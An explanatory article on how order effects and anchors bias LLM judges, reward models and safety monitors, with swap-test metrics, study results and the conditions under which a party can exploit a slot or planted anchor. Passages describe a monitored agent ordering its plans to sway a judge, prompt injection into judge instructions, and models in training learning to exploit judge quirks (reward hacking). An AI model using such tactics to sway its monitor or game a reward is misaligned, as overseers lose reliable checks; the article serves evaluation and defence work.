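# How order and anchoring effects can be used to manipulate AI judges and monitors

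## AI judges, and when a bias becomes a way to manipulate them

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores a piece of work or chooses between several. The work is usually another model's output, such as a summary, a computer program or an answer to a medical question. Developers turned to LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which check how far a text's wording overlaps with a reference text, miss qualities such as coherence and creativity (Li, Dong and colleagues' 2024 survey, *LLMs-as-Judges*). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers matched human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another.

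In the same experiments, GPT-4 once preferred an answer from GPT-3.5 to a rival's when the GPT-3.5 answer came first, but preferred the rival's when the order was reversed. This is an order effect, a change in verdict caused only by the order of the material. An anchor is a value, label or opinion that comes before a judgment and pulls the judgment towards itself. Order effects and anchors both make verdicts less accurate, and someone who gains from a verdict may be able to manipulate it by arranging the order or supplying the anchor.

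### Judges, reward models and monitors

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function, R = P(X, C). X is the item or items to evaluate. C is the context, which can include instructions, criteria, worked examples and the history of the interaction. R is the result, which can be a score, a label, a ranking or a choice, sometimes with a written rationale. The model reads X and C as one continuous text, so nothing guarantees that only X affects R.

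An example from Zheng and colleagues shows an AI judge in ordinary use. A user asks for three examples of how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. One assistant repeats itself about the money supply, while the other discusses interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 receives the whole conversation with both sets of answers, writes a short comparison and picks the second assistant.

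A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt, and training uses these scores to make another model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. An LLM judge can serve as the reward model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes a common training procedure called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model in training writes several responses to one prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers to a mathematics question earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the accepted answer gets roughly +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then pushes the model towards the accepted answer equally strongly whether that answer is right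 or wrong.

A monitor reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags what looks unsafe. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line or a mailbox. In the experiments in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a monitor rates the risk of an action from 0 to 10, or approves or rejects a code change.

Monitors of this kind already make decisions in place of people. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether a command may run, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The monitor would block that command, since the user may have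 meant only the local copies. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). In the company's controlled study, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands that the experimenters slipped into their sessions, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is a strong argument for using the monitor, but it also means that anything that sways the monitor now matters more, because in most cases no person looks at the command before it runs.

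### Four formats of judgment

In the simplest format, the judge scores a single answer, for example by rating a summary's coherence or concision. In a pairwise comparison, it sees two summaries of the same article and picks the better one or declares a tie. It can also choose from a list or rank the whole list, as when a search engine orders documents by relevance.

Scoring against a rubric breaks the judgment into stated criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), each criterion has a weight, and one call to the judge returns a 1 or a 0 for each. The reward is the weighted sum divided by the total weight. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets the first and third criteria earns 4 out of 6, or about 0.67. Other rubrics describe the bands of a scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from 0 to 5 with six bands, from "unacceptable"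 to "excellent", and accepted anything that scored 4.0 or more.

The number of comparisons grows quickly when a judge compares every pair, since ten candidates make 45 pairs. Single scores scale better, but Zheng and colleagues warn that they can miss small differences and may drift when the evaluator changes the judge model. The two formats also don't always agree. Li and colleagues point out that an answer that scored 5 may lose a direct comparison with one that scored 4. They also note that a judge may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

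The formats are also open to different biases. A judge that compares answers can show position bias, an order effect in which it favours the answer in a particular position, such as the first, regardless of which answer is there. A judge that scores one answer at a time avoids this bias, but an earlier score in its prompt can still act as an anchor. A rubric can introduce other order effects, through the order of its criteria and of the points on its scale.

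### The human experiments behind the terms

The vocabulary of anchoring comes from research on people. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The same article describes an order effect that works through an anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 when the sequence started with 8 and 512 when it started with 1 (the right answer is 40,320). Tversky and Kahneman argued that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted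 too little, so the order of the numbers determined the starting point. They described such errors as "systematic and predictable", and this predictability lets other people exploit them.

Similar behaviour in a language model does not show that the same mechanism produces it. Not every anchor is harmful. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that human raters whose individual ratings are noisy can become better calibrated when they see earlier scores, because those scores carry information. They therefore drew the earlier scores at random, unrelated to the quality of the answers, so that they could measure anchoring as an error.

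### Noise, bias and exploitation

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three terms:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is variation between repeated calls that is unrelated to any feature of the material, and an evaluator can reduce it by averaging several calls. Bias depends on a feature, such as a slot, a phrase or an earlier score. Averaging calls that share that feature makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Kapetanovic and colleagues made 100 calls for every combination of model, task, prompt condition and sampling temperature (a setting for randomness). For seven of the eight models, the average score still fell when the prompt contained a low prior score.

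A judge that makes random errors will sometimes pick the worse answer, but nobody can deliberately exploit those errors. Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction for models in training, which can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. Two results in their survey show how much this can matter. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.02% on a mathematics test, against 75.85% with clean rewards. On simpler arithmetic tasks, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. The tasks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and random errors can also do serious damage: Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards. Still, the difference in tasks is unlikely to explain why accuracy was about four points lower in one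 case and close to zero in the other.

A systematic bias can also be useless for manipulating a judge. If a judge adds half a point to every answer, the ranking doesn't change, and GRPO cancels the bonus when it subtracts the group average. *Rubric Dropout* relies on this when it compares two judges during training, since a fixed bias moves a judge's curve up or down without changing its shape. A bias can change a ranking only if it affects some candidates more than others, though the extra half point does matter when answers are scored against a fixed pass mark.

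Someone with a stake in the outcome can exploit a judge's bias if they control the cue, can predict which way it will push the judge, and face a judgment close enough for that push to change the result. For order effects, let d be the true difference in quality between an answer and its rival, and let b be the bonus that the judge gives to the first answer. Ignoring noise, the answer's margin is d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second. The answer wins in either position if d is greater than b, and loses in either position if d is less than −b. Between those limits, the winner depends on the order. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer changes when the two answers swap places, is therefore the share of pairs with d between −b and b.

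A candidate's control over its slot is the easiest condition for an evaluator to remove. If the evaluator assigns slots at random, the judge is as biased as before, but no candidate can choose the slot the judge favors.

A party also needs to know which position the judge prefers, because securing the first slot hurts its case if the judge favors the second. A party's initial ignorance of a judge's biases offers only limited protection. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) found in *Turning Bias into Bugs* that judges differ in their stylistic preferences, but that an outsider who sees only the scores can learn a given judge's preferences from a small number of queries.

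A lower score changes the decision only if the answer was close enough to the acceptance threshold of 4.0. Losing a quarter of a point fails an answer that would have scored 4.1, but not one that would have scored 4.6. The average shift in scores is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions change. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a low prior score lowered the scores given by two small models by almost the same amount on average, 0.25 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the acceptance rate fell by 3 percentage points for Llama and 9 for Qwen.

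### Who controls what in a judge's prompt

| Part of the prompt | Who usually controls it | How it can move the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate order | The evaluator | The judge favours a slot |
| Candidate text | The candidate, meaning the person or model whose work is up for judgment | Style, or statements that assert the answer's own quality, raise the score |
| Metadata, such as revision tags, labels and prior scores | An earlier stage of the pipeline | A value or label acts as an anchor |
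| Earlier items and their verdicts | The evaluator, who decides what shares a conversation | Past verdicts pull on the next one |
| Conversation history | The agent under watch, together with its user and its tools | The agent's own account of an action, or signs of who wrote it, change the risk rating |
| Rubric and instructions | The evaluator | Wording and the order of criteria or scale points shift scores |

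The middle column describes the usual case, but who has control can change. If an evaluator lists entries in order of submission, candidates have some influence over their positions through when they submit. A candidate who can fill in a metadata field can put a planted anchor there, meaning an anchor supplied by someone who benefits from the shift it causes.

An attacker seems to gain more from access to the evaluator's side of the prompt than from access to the candidate's. Al Masoud and colleagues review an experiment by Maloyan and Namiot on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. Injections into the judge's standing instructions outperformed injections into the submitted work by 15 percentage points on average. The same review covers work by Ding and colleagues, in which small edits to a rubric cut a judge's accuracy on harmlessness by up to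 27.9%, while its agreement with the benchmark meant to validate it held up. Independent reviewers also rated the edited rubrics higher than the originals. An evaluator who lets other people revise the rubric therefore cannot rely on a validation set to reveal what they changed.

Conversation history is the hardest part to assign, because a monitor needs some of it and the agent writes much of it. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the input to auto mode's monitor so that the agent cannot argue its way past the check. It also removes tool output, where hostile text from outside tends to enter. When Anthropic left both in, the monitor did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorized. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic settled on tool calls plus the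 user's messages. The agent still controls the tool calls, but these are the actions themselves, and it is harder to make an action look harmless than a description of one.

### The same shifts without an adversary

Many of these shifts don't require an adversary. Kapetanovic and colleagues list ordinary ways an earlier score can reach a judge: a tag on a revised draft, a label from a previous stage of the pipeline, or the result of an earlier round of self-evaluation. Khullar and colleagues describe another common design, in which a coding agent writes a change and then reviews it in the same conversation. This setup alone can make the review more lenient.

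Sometimes a line in the evaluator's own instructions biases the judge. *Context Over Content* (2026) held the material constant and varied one line in the instructions about the verdict's consequences. With a line about deployment, the share of borderline-harmful content that DeepSeek-R1 marked as unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. The model's written reasoning did not mention the line in any of 4,560 judgments, so an evaluator who read the explanations would not have noticed its effect.

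Auto mode's monitor has a comparable fault. It let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that had exceeded the user's wishes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but treated an earlier approval or a vague request as consent, even though nobody had planted the approval to mislead it.

Training can lead a model to exploit a judge's bias even when nobody is looking for one. Wang and colleagues added a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the total. The model was not told about the bonus. Responses that happened to contain the feature scored a little higher, so training made them more common. In six of eight settings, the total kept climbing while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. The other two settings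 showed no exploitation, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare in the model's output for training to reinforce it. A model in training can therefore learn to use a cue only if it sometimes produces that cue by chance.

A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of improvement. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) treats a rise in the training rubric's score as inevitable, whether the model has improved or has "merely learned the referee's quirks". Its experiments rescore the final answers with two judges that never see the rubric. One comes from a different model family than the training judge, because a judge from the same family might share its biases and reward the same quirks.

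## Candidate order in comparisons

A pairwise comparison puts two answers in one prompt. The simplest way to test whether their order matters is to swap them and have the judge compare them again. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with pairs that were deliberately difficult to judge. GPT-3.5 answered each opening question in MT-Bench, their set of 80 chatbot questions, twice, so the two answers differed only through random sampling. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75.0% of the pairs and whichever came second in none.

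Part of this bias was a preference for one of the names the prompt gave the answers, "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, and its remaining bias mostly favored the second answer. In most prompts, the labels stay in place when the answers are swapped, so an ordinary swap test measures the combined effect of position and label. The distinction matters little for a candidate, because an answer placed in a given position also gets that position's label.

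### The swap test

A full test has four steps:

1. Show the judge answers X and Y, with X first, and record whether it chooses the first answer, the second or (if the prompt allows it) a tie.
2. Put Y first, change nothing else, and ask again in a fresh conversation.
3. Translate the verdicts from slots into answers. "First" followed by "second" means that X won twice. "First" followed by "first" means that X won once and Y won once.
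4. Repeat some of the comparisons without swapping, to see how often the judge changes its verdict for no reason at all.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these studies, uses three measures. One of them, repetition stability, comes from the fourth step. It is the share of a query's repeats that gave the most common verdict, averaged over all queries. A judge that answers "first, first, second" scores 0.67 on that query. Even a judge that tossed a coin between two options would average 0.75 over three repeats.

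Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge reaches the same result in both orders. The flip rate is the share in which the winner changes from one candidate to the other. The two add up to 100% if every verdict names a winner, but they can total less if the judge can declare a tie, because a change from a win to a tie is inconsistent but isn't a flip.

Preference fairness measures the direction of the inconsistency. Let p be the number of pairs in which the judge chose the first slot both times, r the number in which it chose the second slot both times, and n the number of all pairs. Shi and colleagues weight p and r by their shares of the inconsistent pairs, subtract one from the other, and rescale the result to run from −1 to +1. For two answers the weights cancel, because (r² − p²) / (r + p) = r − p, and the measure comes down to

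preference fairness = (r − p) / n

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of candidates, each in both orders. It picks the same candidate both times on 70 pairs, whichever comes first on 24, and whichever comes second on 6. Its position consistency is 0.70 and its preference fairness is −0.18. If the inconsistent verdicts were only noise, they should split about evenly between the two positions, and a split at least as lopsided as 24 to 6 would occur about once in 700 tests.

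The same number also measures how much a slot helps a candidate. A candidate that always comes first wins the 24 pairs in which the judge follows the first slot, while one that always comes second wins the 6 in which the judge follows the second. A candidate's win rate is therefore 18 percentage points higher in the first slot. This makes preference fairness more useful than consistency for judging how open a comparison is to manipulation. A judge with low consistency and a fairness score near zero makes many errors, but neither slot helps a candidate on average.

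All these figures are specific to one setup. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a guide to a software package for such tests, compares forward and reversed verdicts separately for each combination of prompt template, model and reasoning setting.

### How far verdicts move, and in which direction

Shi and colleagues ran the test on 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and collected over 150,000 judgments. The judges assessed answers from about 40 models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench covers eight kinds of task, from mathematics to roleplay, and the judges compared each model's answer with one from Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot. In DevBench, models produce software design documents such as class diagrams and architecture plans, and the judges compared each design with a human solution.

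Randomness doesn't explain the results. GPT-4's repetition stability on MT-Bench was 0.97, even at a temperature that allows plenty of variation, yet 18% of its verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. The table shows six of the 15 judges and two open models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-4-Scout) from a supplementary test. A negative fairness score means the judge leans towards the first slot, and a positive score towards the second.

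| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench fairness | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
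| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | −0.21 | 0.54 | −0.45 |

On MT-Bench, Llama-4-Scout looks as reliable as GPT-4o. On DevBench, it reached the same result in both orders for only 12% of the pairs, and in nearly all the others it chose whichever candidate came second. A candidate would have won 88 percentage points more of its comparisons by always coming second than by always coming first. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both close to neutral on MT-Bench, but on DevBench GPT-4 favours the first slot and Claude favours the second. An evaluator who tested either judge only on chatbot answers would have missed this bias.

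To find out what drives the differences, Shi and colleagues fitted a regression and removed one factor at a time. Removing the judge's identity increased the unexplained variation in consistency by 34%, compared with 13% for the quality gap between the answers and 2% for the task. For the direction of the bias, the judge also mattered most (32%), followed by the task (6%) and the quality gap (4%). The length of the questions and answers hardly mattered. These figures probably understate the task's role, because the regression estimates a single effect for each task and so can't capture one that pushes some judges towards the first slot and others towards the second.

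Longer lists give a judge more positions to favour. Shi and colleagues asked four judges to choose the best of three answers, in three orders, so that every answer occupied every position once. GPT-4o chose consistently on 68% of the lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 67%, Gemini 1.5 Pro on 55% and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 34%. Some of the drop from the pairwise figures arises because three verdicts now have to match. The fairness score for lists also counts the middle and last positions together, which can hide a preference for the middle. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found a preference for the middle when models chose among three options, in experiments with résumés and colours. The same experiments found that models favoured the first option when all the options were good and later ones when quality was lower, so the favoured position can change within a single task.

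Newer models do not share a common direction of bias either. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran the swap test on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. The model chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one. GPT-4o-mini had 329 such pairs, with 273 for the second slot and 27 for the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 and was less one-sided, with 68 for the second slot and 38 for the first.

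Most of the judges in a benchmark by the independent author Lech Mazur (2026) lean the other way. Mazur built it after GPT-5.4 kept favouring the first option in everyday comparisons. According to *Ingest* (2026), a set of notes on the published data, the benchmark has 193 pairs of nearly identical stories. Each pair consists of two versions of the same short story, one edited by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other by GPT-5.4, with the same limited change. Twenty-seven judges saw every pair in both orders, without the edit request. They rated both stories from 1 to 7 and then named a winner, declared a tie or said they had too little information.

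At the launch in April 2026, the median judge flipped on 45% of the pairs for which it named a winner in both orders. GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, flipped on 66%. A judge that picked winners at random would flip on half the pairs, so noise alone could explain a rate of 45%, but GPT-5.4's rate is too high for that. The average judge also clearly favoured the first story, choosing it 63.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Judges rated a story 0.26 points higher on average when it came first. In a later set of 36 models, the average model chose the first story 64.3% of the time. Mistral Large 3 is the main exception, at 27.4%, and favours the second story more strongly than the average model favours the first.

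A judge can also have a low flip rate because it avoids decisions. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate in the April set, at 20%, but it named a winner in both orders for only 55% of the pairs. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 also had low flip rates but picked winners more often. The April judges were current models in the spring of 2026, so the effect doesn't seem limited to the GPT-4 generation. The benchmark has no human baseline. Mazur has pointed to survey research in which people seem less sensitive to order than these judges, but those people were answering different questions.

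Order also affects more ordinary comparisons, such as those between translations, where the differences affect which system a company buys. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had seven judges compare pairs of machine translations on faithfulness, fluency and consistency of style. The judges were older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For translations from English to Chinese, their average position consistency was between 65.6% and 67.4% on the three criteria, so about a third of the verdicts changed when the two translations were swapped, including changes to and from a tie. GPT-4o did worst on style, where nearly half its verdicts changed and it chose the first slot 70.0% of the time and the second 29.5%. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 81.0% consistency on fluency.

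Agreement with human judgments can hide this instability. When Gao and colleagues combined DeepSeek-R1's three verdicts into one overall decision, 23.5% of the decisions still changed with the order. Yet agreement with the human annotators was 65.3% in the original order and 65.9% after the swap, because changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out. For MT-Ranker-XXL, a model trained specifically to rank translations, agreement fell from 61.6% to 41.9% after the swap, so an evaluator who validated it against human labels in only one order could see either figure.

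### Does closeness explain the differences?

Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, found almost the opposite. Position bias, measured as the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second, was 0.04 or less for all five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Soumik calls this negligible and suggests that better instruction tuning has reduced the problem since the early studies. The experiments date from April to June 2025.

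The choice of test material is a better explanation. Soumik measured the bias on 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge could avoid bias just by noticing that the two texts were the same. Zheng and colleagues had found in 2023 that their judges always declared a tie between identical answers. One of those judges, Claude-v1, was consistent on less than a quarter of pairs whose answers differed slightly, so a test with identical answers would have missed its bias.

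Soumik's own results on ordinary pairs point the same way. The five judges also compared 400 pairs from MT-Bench, first in one order and then in both, counting any disagreement between the two verdicts as a tie. GPT-4o's ties rose from 14 to 83 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 12 to 54. Across the five judges, the additional ties amounted to between 8% and 17% of the pairs. They came disproportionately from verdicts for the first answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 34 fewer verdicts for the first answer and 8 fewer for the second, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had 28 and 6 fewer. Soumik calls this "position sensitivity" and distinguishes it from position bias, but a candidate that could choose the first slot would still gain from it.

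So identical answers produce almost no order effect, nearly identical stories produce a very large one, and ordinary chatbot answers fall in between. This fits the idea that judges choose by position when the difference in quality is too small to decide the comparison, except when they can recognize an exact copy. Shi and colleagues also found that every judge was more consistent when the quality gap was larger. The pairs that judges disagreed on most tended to be close in quality and to produce position bias in most judges.

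Part of that relationship comes from the way Shi and colleagues measured the gap. They started from each candidate's overall win rate, with half a win for every tie and every inconsistent pair:

win rate = (consistent wins + ½ × (ties + inconsistent pairs)) / all pairs

The gap is the distance between this rate and 0.5. A judge that always chose the first slot would make every pair inconsistent, giving every candidate a win rate of 0.5 and a gap of zero, however good its answers were. The gap can never be larger than half the consistency. Low consistency therefore produces small gaps by arithmetic, and the regression can't show how much the gap affects consistency.

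Gao and colleagues offer a check that avoids this circularity, because they sorted the translations by human agreement. They counted a pair as easy if all three annotators agreed and hard if only two did. If closeness were the main cause, the judges should be less consistent on the hard pairs. For fluency in English-to-Chinese translation, they were less consistent, averaging 59% on hard pairs and 70% on easy ones. For fluency in Russian-to-Chinese translation, they were more consistent on hard pairs, averaging 74% compared with 68% on easy ones. Across the six combinations of language and criterion, consistency was lower on hard pairs in three and higher in three. These results suggest that closeness is only part of the cause, but they don't refute the explanation, because the groups of hard pairs are small and three annotators can agree about a very slight difference.

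The studies that used GPT-4o as the judge can be roughly compared, although they used different versions of it. Swapping the order of the candidates changed about 17% of its verdicts on Soumik's MT-Bench pairs, 24% on those of Shi and colleagues, and 48.5% when it judged the style of translations. The closeness of the candidates may account for some of this range, but it does not explain well why Llama-4-Scout's consistency was 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.12 on the other. Published figures cannot replace a swap test with the evaluator's own judge, prompt and material.

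### What a slot is worth

A small model shows how a bias of ordinary size translates into wins. Here d is the quality advantage of the answer shown first, and b is again the judge's bonus for the first slot. With random variation in the judge's verdicts, the slot no longer settles a comparison outright, but it changes the odds:

P(choose the answer shown first) = σ(d + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

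The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the answers are equally good, d is zero, and a bonus of b = 0.588 gives the first answer a 64.3% chance of being picked. That is the average rate at which the 36 models in Mazur's set picked the answer shown first.

Suppose a candidate would win 45% of its comparisons before a judge with no position bias. Its quality disadvantage is d = ln(0.45 / 0.55), or about −0.20. If it always comes first, it gets the position bonus of 0.588 and wins with probability σ(−0.20 + 0.588), or about 60%. If it always comes second, its rival gets the bonus, and the candidate wins with probability σ(−0.20 − 0.588), or about 31%. The following table repeats the calculation for other candidates.

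| Win rate without bias | Always first | Always second | Each slot half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 50% | 24% | 37% |
| 45% | 60% | 31% | 45% |
| 50% | 64% | 36% | 50% |
| 90% | 94% | 83% | 89% |

A candidate that should lose almost two thirds of its comparisons can reach a draw by always coming first. A candidate that should win 45% of the time wins 28 points more often in first position than in second. The gap is only 11 points for a candidate that should win 90% of the time, because a clearly better answer wins from either position most of the time. Order is therefore most useful for reversing close results, which are common when developers compare successive versions of one model.

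The calculation assumes that the bonus is the same for every pair. In practice it varies with the task and perhaps with the quality of the answers, so the percentages are illustrative, not forecasts for any real judge. The sign of b matters more than its size. Mistral Large 3's pick rate of 27.4% corresponds to b = −0.97. With that judge, the same candidate would win about 24% of its comparisons if it always came first and 68% if it always came second.

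### Who can secure the better slot

Many evaluators set the order once, often without thinking about it, in a prompt template that puts, for example, the new model's answer first and the existing model's answer second. But a developer who compares a product with a competitor's can choose the favourable order on purpose, or run both orders and publish the better result. In the example above, a model that would win 45% of comparisons without order bias appears to win 60%. Every verdict in the published records would be genuine, and a reader could detect the problem only by rerunning the comparisons in the opposite order.

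In other systems an earlier step determines the order. A database may sort suppliers by name, and a search engine may pass documents on by rank. Anyone who can influence the name or the rank has some influence over a candidate's position. An agent has more direct control when it writes several plans into one message and asks a judge to choose between them. It can put the plan it favours in whichever position helps, and nothing in the text of the plans would look unusual.

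An outsider can find out which slot a public model favours by running a swap test on similar material. Mazur's results give a first guess without testing, but that guess can be unreliable because a model's preference can change with the material. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, is neutral on the chatbot answers in MT-Bench but favours the second of two design documents in DevBench.

If the evaluator assigns slots at random, a candidate that deserves to win 45% of the time wins 45.4% in the model, so a ranking based on many comparisons comes out almost right. Zheng and colleagues recommend random order only at a large scale, which makes sense because one answer still has the better slot in any single comparison. If a company uses a judge to choose one applicant or one plan, random order prevents manipulation of the slots, but chance then decides which candidate gets the advantage. The company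 can avoid this with order averaging, which means judging the candidates in several orders and combining the verdicts.

### Why the order reaches the verdict

Zheng and colleagues suspected two sources of the bias: the training data and the left-to-right design of the models. A language model represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses a mechanism called attention to let each token draw on information from others. In most current models attention is causal, so a token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model can therefore use the first answer when it processes the second, but not the reverse. It can compare the two fully only in the text that follows them, after it has already built its representations of both.

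Position encoding adds a second difference. Attention by itself has no measure of distance, so models include information about each token's position. The second answer is closer to where the judge writes its verdict, and distance can affect how strongly each answer influences the verdict. Swapping the answers changes both the direction in which information can flow between them and their distance from the verdict.

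A method named PINE, for position-invariant inference, removes both differences inside the model without further training. First, it replaces causal attention between the candidates with attention in both directions, so that each answer can draw on the other. Second, it determines the candidates' relative order from the model's own attention values rather than from their order in the prompt. Swapping the answers in the prompt therefore does not change the verdict. On pairs of answers to reasoning problems, PINE improved the judges' performance by 8 to 10 percentage points, enough for Llama-3-70B-Instruct to overtake a version of GPT-4 from January 2024.

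This is good evidence that order affects the verdict through causal attention and position encoding. These mechanisms don't explain which slot a model favours, because models with the same left-to-right design favour different slots. Llama-4-Scout's strong preference for the second slot appeared on one benchmark and nearly disappeared on the other. Training presumably determines how a model uses the asymmetry, but none of these experiments traces a preference to particular training data. PINE also requires access to the model's internal computations, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, such methods can't be used on the closed commercial models that many evaluators use as judges.

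## The order of options and criteria in a rubric

A judge that reads only one answer can still show position bias, because a rubric that describes each score turns the judgment into a multiple-choice question. On a five-point scale, the judge reads descriptions of the scores from 1 to 5 and picks the one that fits best. It may favour a description because of its position in the list.

The position of the correct answer can change a language model's score on a multiple-choice test. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the correct answer to the same slot in every question of MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. Llama-30B scored 53.1% on the original test, 68.2% when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. Much of this effect came from a preference for certain letters. When GPT-3.5-Turbo chose between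 the option texts without letters, the imbalance between options fell by about four fifths. In a rubric, the label is the score itself, so a judge that gives too many 5s may favour the last slot or may just be generous.

### Rotating the score options

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, used balanced rotations to separate the effect of a score's slot in the list from the effect of the score itself. They started with the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and repeatedly moved the first score to the end (2, 3, 4, 5, 1 came next), which gave five lists. They made five more from the reverse order. Across the ten lists, every score appears in every slot exactly twice. A judge that ignores order and always gives a certain answer a 4 will therefore pick each slot twice. The same is true for any other score, so over many answers each slot should receive 20% of such a judge's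 choices.

Six open-weight judges scored 2,816 items this way: chatbot answers from MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, stories from HANNA, and news summaries from SummEval. The table shows how often each judge chose the first and last slots on the two sets with human ratings.

| Judge | SummEval, first slot | SummEval, last slot | HANNA, first slot | HANNA, last slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 13.9% | 29.3% |
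| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 21.3% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 17.4% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 21.6% | 21.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 26.4% | 18.9% |

Gemma-3-27B favours the last slot, GPT-OSS-20B favours the first, and GPT-OSS-120B is close to even. In a chi-squared test, the counts differed significantly from an even split in every case in the table except GPT-OSS-120B on HANNA. On the two smaller chatbot sets, four of the twelve results were not significant. The direction of each model's preference was fairly stable across datasets, more so than in comparisons between candidates, though Gemma-3-12B leaned towards the first slot on Vicuna-Bench and the last on the other three sets.

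Xu and colleagues also fitted a model that splits each choice into three parts:

P(choose a score) ∝ exp(fit + leniency + slot)

Fit is how well the score's description matches the answer, leniency is the judge's general tendency to give that score, and slot is the bonus for the score's place in the list. The standard deviation of the slot bonus was 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B. If the bonus rises evenly from the first slot to the last, a standard deviation of about 0.7 means a step of 0.5 per slot. Suppose an answer lies exactly on the border between a 4 and a 5. With the scores listed from 1 to 5, the judge picks the 5 with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. Reversing the list lowers that probability to 38% and the expected score from 4.62 to 4.38, although the answer and the rubric's wording are the same.

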